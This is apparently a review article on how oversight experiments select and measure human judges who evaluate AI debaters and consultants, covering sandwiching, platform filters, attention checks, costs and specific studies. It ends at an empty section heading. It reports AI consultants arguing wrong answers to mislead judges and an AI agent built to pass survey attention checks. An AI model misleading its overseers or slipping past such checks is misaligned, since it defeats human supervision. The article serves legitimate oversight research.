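# Screening tests and baseline skill measures for human judges in AI oversight experiments

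## What oversight judges do and why differences in their skill matter

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot fully check the work. For example, a lawyer with enough time can find the mistakes in a contract drafted by an AI system, but a person without legal training usually cannot, and even the lawyer may be unable to as the systems improve. Researchers have proposed several procedures that might help supervisors who cannot fully check the work, and they test these procedures with human participants. A typical experiment gives each participant hard questions with answers or arguments from an AI system, asks which answer is right, and counts the correct decisions.

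The participant who decides is the *oversight judge*, and the procedure under test is the *oversight protocol*. A protocol can be as simple as a chat with the AI system before answering, or it can add a second system that criticises the first, or guidance on how to check claims online. Some judges are far better at deciding than others, with or without a protocol. Experimenters can test candidates and admit only those who pass, or they can admit everybody, record each person's skill, and use that record in the analysis.

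### Known answers and sandwiching

Scoring a judge requires an answer key, but oversight matters most for questions that have none. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed starting with questions to which the experimenter knows the answer and the judge does not. The wrong answer also has to be plausible. The judge needs at least a few facts to check, so a debate about the result of a coin flip the judge didn't see would not be useful.

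A common way to meet these conditions is *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned it into a working experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The AI model sits between two groups of people. The judges understand the task but lack some knowledge or skill that the model has. The experts know enough to tell whether the judges succeeded, and they stay out of the experiment until the end. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or textbooks, and clinicians then assess the result. The judges are in roughly the position everyone may be in with more capable systems, except that here experts can catch their errors.

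Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing live experts with test questions that have published answers. They took questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and QuALITY, which asks about stories of about 5,000 words. Judges had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so the time limit put people who could otherwise have answered in the position of non-experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses experts for comparison, and measures success by how close supervision by non-experts comes to supervision by experts.

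### Debate, consultancy and the control condition

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each trying only to win, and the judge picks one answer. Irving and Askell hoped that the more convincing case would be the true one, because an honest debater can point out the flaw in a false argument, and a judge can often understand a flaw they couldn't have found alone.

In *consultancy*, a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50 percent on two-way questions. In the experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews, judges do worse under this arrangement than under debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) instead used *open consultancy*, where the AI system supports the answer it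 would have given anyway. A judge who always believes the system then does as well as the system itself. The judges in the paper's first study did not beat that score, ending at 71 percent correct after questioning a model that scored 75 percent on its own.

To tell whether a protocol helps, researchers compare it with a *control condition*. The *treatment effect* is the difference in judge accuracy that the protocol causes relative to that control. If a group of judges would get 62 percent right unaided and 70 percent right with debate, the effect of debate is 8 points. The effect depends as much on the control as on the protocol. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object to both of the usual controls, unaided judgment and ordinary consultancy. They argue that unaided judges often see less information than judges in a debate,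 so beating them proves little, and that beating consultancy shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

They also propose replacing accuracy with a measure of how far the protocol favours truth over falsehood. If a judge believes a truthful AI system with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. For debates in which both sides write simultaneously, this score amounts to judge accuracy. Accuracy remains the usual measure.

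If judges could choose their condition, the more diligent ones might all pick debate, and researchers would mistake the effect of their diligence for an effect of debate. Researchers therefore use *random assignment*, letting chance decide who works under which condition. This makes the groups equal only on average over many repetitions, so in any one experiment one group will be somewhat stronger. The *standard error* measures how much that could matter. It is the typical distance between the estimated effect and the true one if researchers repeated the study with new judges and new questions.

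### Why ten judges can hide a real effect

Judges' scores vary partly because some judges know more or reason better, and partly because some questions are harder than others. The rest of the variation is chance, which has a large effect in a short session. For example, a judge whose long-run accuracy is 60 percent will usually score between 40 and 80 percent on a set of 20 questions.

Asking each judge more questions shrinks the part due to luck, and giving both groups the same questions removes most of the part due to difficulty, but neither step reduces the differences in skill between judges. The table below uses invented numbers to show the effect of those differences. Ten judges answer so many questions that luck no longer affects their scores, and debate raises every judge's accuracy by exactly 8 points.

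| Control judge | Unaided accuracy | Observed score | Debate judge | Unaided accuracy | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 48 | F | 42 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 55 | G | 50 | 58 |
| C | 62 | 62 | H | 58 | 66 |
| D | 70 | 70 | I | 64 | 72 |
| E | 75 | 75 | J | 71 | 79 |
| **Mean** | **62** | **62** | | **57** | **65** |

Researchers who see only the observed scores will estimate an effect of 3 points with a standard error of about 7, which is compatible with anything from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 19. Part of the problem is chance, since the debate group happened to start 5 points weaker. But even if the groups had started with equal average skill, an estimate of 8 with a standard error of 7 would still be indistinguishable from no effect. With judges this unequal, the researchers would need a little over thirty in each condition to have the conventional 80 percent chance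 of detecting the 8-point effect.

Psychologists have long known about this problem. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, analyzed a reaction-time experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words. Differences between people accounted for 29 percent of the variance and differences between words for 6 percent, with nearly all the rest unexplained. They warn that when a study has too few participants, the number of items needed to compensate can be infinite. In simulations on other reaction-time data, Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, found that most effects were more likely to be detected with many participants doing few trials each than with few participants doing many.

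In a more drastic recent example, *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. The identity of the rater accounted for 29.1 percent of the random variation and the difficulty of the sentence for 7.3 percent. In a conventional analysis, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none remained significant. They calculated that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

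The percentages should not be applied to oversight, because these were opinions on a five-point scale and much of the difference came from some raters being more generous than others (one averaged 2.86 and another 4.35). Generosity does not explain why adding sentences helps only up to a limit, which happens because the raters disagreed about which models were better. The equivalent problem in oversight is a protocol that helps some judges more than others, and a record of each judge's general skill only partly corrects for that. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) similarly reports that statistical significance weakens once the analysis allows for variation between raters, and that larger budgets are needed to compensate.

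Experimenters could also have every judge work under both conditions, so that general skill cancels out, but one session may affect the next. For this reason, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave each human judge a single debate, and so had to compare different people.

### A skill measure as a gate and as a covariate

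Suppose the researchers had given the judges in the table a *pretest* of unaided accuracy. They could then admit only judges who scored at or above a *cut-off* of 60, which would leave C, D, E, I and J. The estimated effect among these five is 6.5 points, and the standard error falls to about 5 because they resemble each other more. Since the cut-off excludes half the judges, the researchers would normally recruit replacements until they had ten who passed.

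The gate also limits the result to people who score at least 60 unaided, which does no harm in the table only because debate helps everyone there equally. Irving and Askell suspected that debate instead amplifies whatever the judge brings to it. It would then work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below, whose biases a skilled debater could exploit. They called this an intuition, and the threshold could well differ from question to question. If they are right, a study of screened judges will report a benefit that unscreened overseers would not get. Carro and colleagues found that judges who were less confident before the debate gained about 4 points more than confident ones. This is a slight hint of the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant, and confidence is a poor proxy for skill.

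The same pretest can instead be used as a *covariate*, which excludes nobody. The analysis then compares each judge's score with the score the pretest predicts. F, for example, scores 50 percent, 8 points above the 42 that F manages unaided. All five debate judges beat their predictions by 8 points and the control judges match theirs exactly, so the estimated effect is 8 points. No real pretest predicts this well, so the gain in precision will be smaller in practice. The analysis still estimates the average effect over everybody admitted, and the covariate changes only the precision of that estimate.

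Accounting for judges' initial answers can still change a single study's results considerably. Carro and colleagues asked judges for an answer before and after the protocol. Judges who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, while judges in consultancy went from 51.3 to 48.8. Debate leads by 9 points if we compare only final scores, but by 19 if we compare the changes. The larger figure is probably too high, because people who guess twice on a two-choice question drift back towards 50 percent, so a group that starts at 41 would have risen a little anyway. An analysis that uses the first answer as a covariate will usually give an estimate between the two, because it adjusts for the first answer only as far as it predicts the second.

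### Effort, understanding and ability

Some screening tests are meant to exclude judges who make little effort. A judge who clicks through without reading answers at random, so removing such judges reduces noise without much changing the group the study is about, unless the reviewers who will do the real work also rush.

Other screening tests check whether judges understand the instructions. A conscientious judge may still mistake the consultant for a neutral adviser or miss the button that resets the conversation. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* includes errors of this general kind in its theory, whose guarantees depend partly on how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. Clearer instructions or a practice round can reduce such errors, so a candidate who fails a comprehension question may still be suitable.

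Ability is how well a judge can perform when they are trying and understand the task. Screening on ability is more likely to change the treatment effect itself than screening on effort or understanding. Recchia and colleagues treated ability separately. They excluded participants who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. They also tested numeracy and logical reasoning, but excluded nobody on the results and planned to use some of the scores as covariates. The scores were of little use, since even numeracy, the best of them, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25. The tests also came after the main task, so fatigue could in principle have affected the scores. Testing judges before assignment avoids this problem.

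A screening test can also exclude judges who score too high. Bowman and colleagues left out the best judge in each of their two groups of five. On the exam questions, that judge scored 84 percent unaided, against 57 percent for the others, and beat the model, whereas a sandwiching experiment needs judges who are weaker than the model. They acknowledged that excluding such people makes it harder to observe cases where the model's help does no good.

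A single test score often mixes the three. A candidate may fail a short reasoning test because they rushed, misread an instruction or lacked the ability, and a cut-off excludes them in every case. A test can also measure the wrong ability. Irving and Askell point out that expertise in a subject may be quite different from skill at judging a debate about it, and they did not assume that good filters exist.

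## How screening works on crowdwork platforms and in contractor pools

Researchers who need human judges often recruit them on online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The researcher posts a short task with a fixed payment, and anyone who meets the conditions can take it. Because researchers never meet these workers, they usually screen them in steps, from free filters to trial work that takes an hour or more.

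### Platform filters

Mechanical Turk and Prolific both record how many tasks a worker has completed and what share of them clients approved. A *platform filter* is an admission rule that uses this record or the worker's profile. For *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) recruited Mechanical Turk workers to compare answers from language models. They required at least 1,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 99 percent and an address in one of six English-speaking countries. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked mock jurors on Prolific to divide the blame for harms involving AI systems. They required US residence, fluent English, a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of at least 99 percent, but excluded anyone with more than 1,000 completed studies because full-time crowdworkers might not resemble ordinary jurors.

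Most filters are free to apply, but an approval rate is a weak measure of skill because it reflects how often clients refuse to pay, which they seldom do. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined 712,930 Prolific submissions and found that clients had approved 99.7 percent of those completed without AI help. A typical worker therefore passes a 99 percent threshold without being unusually skilled.

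Filters also exclude newcomers regardless of ability. A worker with 50 approved tasks and one rejection has an approval rate of about 98 percent and fails any filter set higher, even if the rejection was the client's mistake. A degree requirement excludes capable people who never went to university.

Amazon gives some workers a *Masters* badge, and clients can restrict a task to people who hold it. Li and colleagues required the badge at first, but dropped the requirement because badge holders cost more and their work was not significantly better.

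### Attention checks and comprehension quizzes

An *attention check* tests whether a person is reading the instructions. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) included one in a test for people who would evaluate automatic summaries. A highlighted instruction told candidates to ignore the task and select particular answers. Of 200 Mechanical Turk workers, 62 failed the check, although all of them had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent. Excluding those 62 raised average agreement between candidates from 0.25 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

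A check like this takes seconds, so the main cost is paying the people who fail. It catches only people who are careless at that moment, and it does not measure ability.

Miyama, Nakamura and Yamanaka (2026), in *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments*, used a graded measure of care instead. Participants held a bank card against the screen and resized a picture until it matched, which took about nine seconds. Among 519 iPhone users in one experiment, 60 percent came within 2 millimetres and 28 percent were off by 10 millimetres or more. The main task was to tap targets of different sizes. In simulated samples of 40 people who had all passed a 1-millimetre cut-off, a standard model of tapping errors explained 98 percent of the variation on target sizes not used to fit it. When everyone in the sample had failed the cut-off, the model explained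 88 percent.

Miyama and colleagues meant their task to establish minimum effort, not to select the most skilful participants. They acknowledge that a strict cut-off shrinks the sample and that the task misses people who behave well only until the main experiment starts. The task can also exclude conscientious people with motor or visual impairments.

An attention check can easily become a test of reading comprehension by accident. Nguyen and colleagues had jurors answer nine to twelve yes-or-no questions about each of two cases, with a pass mark of 60 percent. They had planned to withhold payment from anyone who failed both checks, but realised that the questions demanded more reading comprehension than an ordinary attention check. They therefore paid the four people who failed both and discarded only their data.

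A *comprehension quiz* tests whether candidates understand the instructions. Before the main study, the same jurors had to solve an arithmetic problem and answer six questions about what counts as legally relevant fault. The researchers allowed unlimited attempts, told people which answers were wrong, and encouraged them to withdraw if they struggled. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up, 6 ran out of time and 212 finished.

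A quiz with unlimited attempts excludes few people who are willing to persist, and it teaches candidates while testing them, but some people will pass without understanding. Three of the six questions had only two possible answers, so a candidate who learned that an answer was wrong could switch to the other. Some of the 94 may also have understood well but lost interest. Their time probably went unpaid, which is easy to overlook, because Prolific ordinarily pays nothing for a study that a participant abandons.

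### Task-specific tests with known answers

Li and colleagues tested candidates on the work itself. They took 200 prompts from online forums, generated two answers to each with a language model, and had four researchers pick the better one. From these they chose ten pairs that required careful reading and on which all four researchers agreed. Candidates had to match the researchers on more than 85 percent of the pairs and explain each choice in writing, and the researchers removed people whose explanations made no sense. They kept 29 of 1,000 applicants.

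Most of the effort in such a test goes into producing the questions. If each researcher judged every pair, the ten questions required 800 expert judgments. Smaller teams often write the questions by hand. For a similar comparison of chatbot answers, one group wrote ten examples based on its own guidelines, admitted Prolific workers who scored above 80 percent, and paid the resulting 21 judges $15 an hour. Both tests had ten questions and required at least nine correct answers, so a single mistake can decide whether a capable person gets in.

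These tests measured agreement with the people who wrote them. When the task is choosing between chatbot answers, a candidate can fail for having reasonable preferences that the researchers do not share. This is less of a problem in oversight experiments, which usually have factual answer keys. But a test containing only questions that experts agree on may be a poor predictor of how a judge will handle contested ones.

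*Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) compared an easy and a hard screening test on images of cattle from farm cameras. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like membrane, a sign of calving, was visible on a cow. In the hard task, they decided whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose among four descriptions of the image. Candidates needed 8 of 10 correct on the easy test or 5 of 7 on the hard one. The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly after the researchers combined three workers' answers for each image, with the number of workers in brackets.

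| Condition for admission | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 (194) | 64.5 (40) |
| Masters badge | 94.4 (24) | 52.8 (26) |
| Easy test | 93.2 (26) | 71.7 (17) |
| Hard test | 96.4 (16) | 76.1 (19) |

Workers who had passed the hard test did best on both tasks, even though the easy test more closely matched the easy task. Morinaga and colleagues took this as a sign that the tests may measure diligence as well as skill at a particular task. Workers with the Masters badge did better on the easy task but had the worst results of any group on the hard one, which is closer to what oversight judges have to do.

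The groups are small, though, so two or three good workers could account for some of these gaps. Morinaga and colleagues report that every screened group differed significantly from the unscreened one, but they used a chi-square test, which treats labels as independent even when the same few people supplied many of them. People who passed a test also had to accept an invitation to come back for the main task, so part of their advantage may come from willingness to return.

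### Paid trial work and the case against tests

*POQue* (Vallurupalli, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) did not use a qualification test for its Mechanical Turk workers, who read short stories and described how each one ended and what changed for a chosen character. The researchers argued that a test can keep out spam but also excludes capable people who misunderstand something at first and would improve with feedback. They kept the platform filters, read each worker's first 10 to 30 annotations, sent comments, and paid workers a bonus for the time they spent on this exchange.

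The final dataset includes annotations from 163 workers. The researchers removed the annotations of 26 others, ten of whom had plainly made no effort and sixteen of whom seemed to be trying but still did not follow the instructions after repeated feedback. They kept about 86 percent of the workers, while Li and colleagues kept 3 percent of their applicants.

The contrast is only rough, because the tasks differ and the standards may too. Vallurupalli and colleagues also had no comparison group that took a test, so nobody knows how many of the 163 would have failed one. They had other workers rate 1,545 of the annotations on five-point scales, and 1,196 of these averaged at least 3 on every part of the evaluation, which is respectable for a group with so little selection.

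Trial work measures how someone performs on the real task after instruction, which is probably what a researcher most wants to know. At $0.50 per annotation, the trial cost $5 to $15 per worker, and the annotations were usable if the worker stayed. Staff time was the larger expense, since staff had to read about 1,900 to 5,700 annotations if all 189 workers completed the trial.

Feedback of this kind makes sense when workers stay for a long time, as these did, annotating 43 stories each on average. It suits a one-hour oversight experiment much less well. Feedback also trains the judges, so they finish a trial with different skills from those they had when they applied. A study of how well untrained reviewers use debate would need to give the pretest before any coaching.

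### Endurance tasks and the full cost of finding twelve workers

An *endurance task* tests whether people who can do the work will keep doing it. Zhang and colleagues used one as the last stage of a recruitment process that included nearly all the steps described so far.

Researchers recruited 200 workers in four rounds of 50. The workers first studied definitions and examples of six qualities of a summary, such as whether it was faithful to the article and included everything important, and restated the instructions in their own words. They then rated three summaries on all six qualities, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. Of the 200 workers, 62 failed an attention check and another 112 made more than one mistake. Of the remaining 26, 8 had a perfect score.

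The endurance task took about an hour and had ten parts, each with an article and four summaries to rate for importance on a ten-point scale. Zhang and colleagues found that they needed at least eight parts from a worker to distinguish the ratings from random noise. Of the 26 workers, seven never began, seven stopped partway, and 12 finished.

The hour-long last stage measures free time and interest as well as stamina. Only four of the eight workers with perfect scores completed it. It also let through one worker who submitted ratings faster than a person could have read the articles. Without that worker, agreement among the remaining workers rose from 0.396 to 0.454.

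The whole process cost $514, or $42.80 for each worker found. Of this, $280 went on the qualification test and $234 on the endurance task, including Amazon's fees. The researchers seem to have calculated the cost of the endurance task as if all 26 workers had finished it, so actual spending may have been lower. But the test paid only $1 for what the researchers estimate is half an hour's work. If it had paid $7.50 an hour, as the endurance task did, each worker found would have cost about $107.

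The twelve workers who passed the screening then compared summaries with a reference summary, the task for which Zhang and colleagues had recruited them. Eight finished within a week, and their agreement was 0.534. Among 276 other workers who had passed only the platform filters, agreement was 0.080, barely better than chance. The researchers tried to improve the unscreened data with a statistical method that estimates each worker's competence from the pattern of answers. Agreement rose to 0.380, but they had to discard four in five workers, and each remaining worker cost $175, compared with $27 for each screened worker.

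Workers can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. On a random sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' ratings. Zhang and colleagues caution that the confidence interval, from −0.61 to 0.65, is too wide for any conclusion. The study therefore doesn't establish that the workers were inaccurate, but it also offers no evidence that screening made them more accurate. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a check of correctness. Researchers who use this screening process in an oversight experiment would need that check, because such experiments measure accuracy.

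### Open platforms and vetted pools

Researchers can also pay others to do some of the screening. CloudResearch offers access to Mechanical Turk workers it has already vetted. Specialist data vendors recruit and test workers, then sell their labour to AI developers and researchers. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, clients read applications themselves, can interview applicants, and hire by the hour or by the project.

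Zhang and colleagues gave the same summary task to eight workers from CloudResearch's vetted pool, whose agreement was 0.513, almost as high as that of the workers the researchers had screened themselves. The CloudResearch workers did no better on correctness, with a correlation of 0.08 with the experts and an equally wide interval. The researchers concluded that their own process was cheaper, at $27 per worker compared with $31 for CloudResearch, but the $27 apparently leaves out the $42.80 spent on finding each worker. At a saving of $4 per task, the screening would pay for itself only after about eleven tasks of that size. CloudResearch would therefore be better for a single experiment, though a team that needs the same judges for months might do better to screen its own.

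Freelancers and vendors' staff are easier to train and to question about odd results, because the relationship lasts longer than one task. They also cost more to manage, and clients who choose people by their profiles tend to miss those without a polished one. Vendors do much of the selection before the researcher sees any candidates. Zhang and colleagues could report that 12 of 200 people passed screening, but a researcher who hires from a vendor often cannot say how many candidates failed or why, which makes it hard to describe the people the results apply to.

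### How candidates get past a test

A fixed set of questions works only while candidates do not know the answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman of CloudResearch found social networks where people exchange advice on getting into paid surveys, as well as Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale. A rule of one attempt per account does not stop someone with a second account from failing a test, learning from it and returning as a new candidate. Researchers sometimes publish the answers themselves, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they printed their whole quiz with its key. This helps others replicate the study but means that nobody should reuse the questions unchanged. Drawing each candidate's questions at random from a larger bank reduces the problem but requires writing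 and checking more questions.

Language models make leaked answers less necessary. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completed surveys on its own and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. This result doesn't measure how common such agents are. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up at most 1 percent of respondents on most platforms. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated their case by conflating distinct risks.

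Platforms have some defences against AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study that recruited about 500 people on Prolific, cites a benchmark in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17 percent of AI agents. Some of the reassurance comes from people with ties to Prolific. One of the five people who replied to Westwood works for the company and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little infiltration, and notes that two of the study's authors are Prolific employees.

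For now, the more likely problem is a real person who consults a chatbot. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely by platform and method. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys with 250 participants and judged that language models helped with fewer than 10 percent of responses on Prolific but more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compared seven survey studies and found significantly more AI-generated responses in those conducted after 2022.

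Sehgal and colleagues observed workers' use of ChatGPT more directly, by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly with their submission records. About 68 percent had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1 percent of their submissions, a rate that had not risen in more than three years. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. The rate among Prolific workers in general could be lower, because many of them use ChatGPT less.

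In an oversight experiment, the share of AI-assisted submissions is probably higher than 1 percent. Workers used ChatGPT more often on long and well-paid studies, and about half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, which a test for judges examines. Nguyen and colleagues banned AI use in their 48-minute study, but found evidence that 9 of the 212 people who finished had used it anyway, and rejected them.

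The harm depends on when a candidate uses the chatbot. One who uses it only on the screening test will judge less well in the study than their score suggests. One who also uses it in the main task adds a second AI system to an experiment on human judgment. In a sandwiching study with an upper limit on skill, a suitable judge who had help might even score too high and be excluded. Scoring the test against experts' answers does not prevent these problems. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.83 with the experts' ratings, far higher than those of any group of workers, so a candidate who copied from it would have looked like the best of them.

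AI use can bias estimates in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help on 10 percent of submissions shrank a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which AI use inflated the estimate.

Countermeasures against AI use work best on written answers. Prolific offers researchers an optional AI detector, which Nguyen and colleagues combined with their own reading of the jurors' explanations. The detector covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers. A judge who asks a chatbot whether answer A or B is correct and then clicks on that answer leaves no text to inspect. The risk of losing payment is little deterrent either. In all 60 cases where the researchers could confirm that the instructions had banned AI and a payment decision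 was on record, the worker was paid.

Spotting AI-written text by eye is also unreliable. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing answers from language models, and most of the 44 had relied on writing style to judge. Xu and Malkin tried asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste, which reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. They recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal text that appears all at once.

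Sehgal and colleagues found that 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64 percent of the AI-assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate of AI use would have fallen from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. A research team that sees each worker once has little chance of recognising such heavy users. Platforms see the same workers in hundreds of studies, and Sehgal and colleagues recommend that they combine the warning signs from all of these studies when they vet workers.

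## How oversight experiments have chosen their judges

Researchers have chosen judges for oversight experiments in very different ways, and the choice determines whose accuracy an experiment measures. One team tested candidates on the task and kept the most accurate. Another kept people who agreed with their colleagues and explained their decisions well. Others mainly wanted people who understood the instructions or delivered work on time.

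### Keeping the most accurate candidates

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested debate on two-choice questions about stories from QuALITY, one of the two collections that Bowman and colleagues used. People wrote one argument for each answer and a counter-argument to each argument. Judges also saw quotations from the story and could open the full text for a few minutes.

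The researchers advertised for judges on Upwork, asked for strong written English and received 144 applications, which they accepted from anywhere. Each applicant described any experience with reading-comprehension questions and wrote two short paragraphs, one on whether logic or evidence is more useful in assessing an argument and the other a persuasive story about a favourite fruit. To earn a "strong hire" rating, an applicant had to answer both prompts, write with few errors, show some thought, and support a point with an example or anecdote. Fifty-six people met this standard. The researchers invited the 32 with the most relevant work experience, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors.

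So far the process had selected applicants for writing and occupation, without having them judge anything. The 32 remaining applicants then did a paid pilot in which they answered each question three times, first after the opening material, then after the counter-arguments, and finally after up to five minutes with the story. Parrish and colleagues kept the 16 who did best on the final answer, or one in nine of the original applicants.

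This last answer depends partly on how quickly a judge can find the right passage in a long story. Someone who weighs arguments well but searches slowly could have lost their place as a judge to a faster reader, even though the experiment was about the arguments.

The researchers also used the pilot to set the time limit for the main task, counting only the 16 judges they kept. Three quarters of these judges' first answers took 101 seconds or less, and three quarters of their answers with the story open took 195 seconds or less. These two times add up to just under five minutes, so the researchers set the limit at five minutes per judgment. This partly fitted the task to the judges who passed, and slower judges might have found the limit tight.

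A trial that decides which judges stay may also change how they answer. Judges answered on a slider whose middle position meant "abstain", and the bonuses made abstaining the best choice for anyone less than 60 percent sure, but they chose sides more confidently than Parrish and colleagues expected. In a survey that 28 of the 32 judges completed, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought their job was to pick an answer. The researchers raised the threshold to 75 percent and promised that nobody would lose their place for abstaining often, although the survey doesn't show that fear of exclusion caused the overconfidence.

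Debate did not help the selected judges. Under the original bonuses, judges without arguments answered 74.8 percent of questions correctly and 17.1 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. With the opening arguments, they answered 72.8 percent correctly and 20.4 percent incorrectly. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was 81 percent without arguments and 78 percent with them. Counter-arguments made almost no difference, and accuracy was about 82 percent either way under the bonuses that encouraged abstention. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

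Parrish and colleagues do not say how many judges they included in the analysis behind this result, but they report one test as F(1,12). When every judge works under every condition, the second number is normally the number of judges minus one, which suggests 13 judges rather than 16. One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that three judges left before the bonuses changed partway through. They would have had no data under the second bonus scheme, and this kind of analysis usually leaves out anyone with missing data for a condition.

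The selection process probably isn't the whole reason for the null result. In an earlier experiment by an overlapping team, reading a single argument for each answer did not help Mechanical Turk workers either. Parrish and colleagues moved to Upwork mainly to find judges who would finish a whole batch of tasks.

### Selecting without correct answers

Michael and colleagues recruited university debaters for a 2023 study. Debating experience works much like a platform filter. It is probably more relevant to the task than a degree or an approval rate, but people who have practised making weak cases sound strong may also be unusually good at noticing when someone else does it. The judges could not read the story themselves and had to rely on what the debaters told them. They did better with debate than with consultancy when people wrote the arguments, but the study found no such benefit when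 the language models of the time wrote them.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the stories hidden from judges but used stronger language models as debaters. They recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a company that finds annotators by referral, and kept 21 after a training phase and a test phase. They chose judges by how well they agreed with one another and by the quality of their written explanations, and did not score the test against correct answers.

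They did this to avoid tuning the experiment to known answers. Researchers who adjust the procedure, including the panel of judges, until accuracy on known questions is high may overstate how well debate would work without an answer key. Khan and colleagues followed the same principle with the AI debaters, which they tuned to persuade judges rather than to produce correct decisions.

An organisation hiring overseers would not always need to be this strict. It could test candidates on old questions with known answers and then give them new questions to judge. The test is useful only if the old questions resemble the new ones, and there may be no similar questions with known answers once AI systems do work that no expert can check.

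Agreement can stand in for accuracy because, when most judges are right, those who often disagree with the majority are often wrong. It fails when many judges make the same mistake. Suppose that candidates answer 20 questions, and that the majority is right on 15 and wrong on 5. These are invented results for two of the candidates:

| | Correct where the majority is right (15) | Correct where the majority is wrong (5) | Accuracy | Agreement with the majority |
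|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 0 | 70% | 95% |
| Ben | 12 | 4 | 80% | 65% |

Ben is the better judge, but selecting judges by their agreement with the majority would mean choosing Ana. She gains credit for agreeing with all five of the majority's mistakes, while Ben loses credit for the four he spots. A judge's accuracy and agreement scores can differ only on questions the majority gets wrong, so the gap between them can't exceed the share of such questions, which is 25 percent here.

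The majority was probably wrong in only a small share of the debates that Khan and colleagues ran. The 21 judges were right 88 percent of the time in the final experiment, and a majority vote would usually do better than that. Consultancy carries more risk, because a persuasive consultant with the wrong answer can mislead many judges in the same way, and judges struggled when the consultant was wrong. The rule is most needed when there is no answer key, but that is also when the risk is hardest to measure, because nobody knows how often the majority is wrong.

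Explanations offer some protection because a reader can see whether a judge relied on a quotation, missed an obvious contradiction or guessed. But a reader who doesn't know the right answer may give high marks to a fluent defence of the wrong one, and some people judge better than they write. If the dataset has an answer key, as QuALITY does, researchers can check after selection whether they kept the more accurate candidates. This is not tuning as long as they then leave the panel unchanged.

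The 21 judges practiced on seven batches of questions over five weeks while the researchers refined the procedure, then had four weeks to answer 47 more questions in the final experiment. The researchers gave no feedback after the initial training, to limit further learning. The final phase produced 953 of the project's 6,476 judgments.

Judges scored 88 percent with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. The difference was significant both when judges read a finished transcript and when they could question the AI systems. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60 percent.

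### Selecting for dependability and understanding

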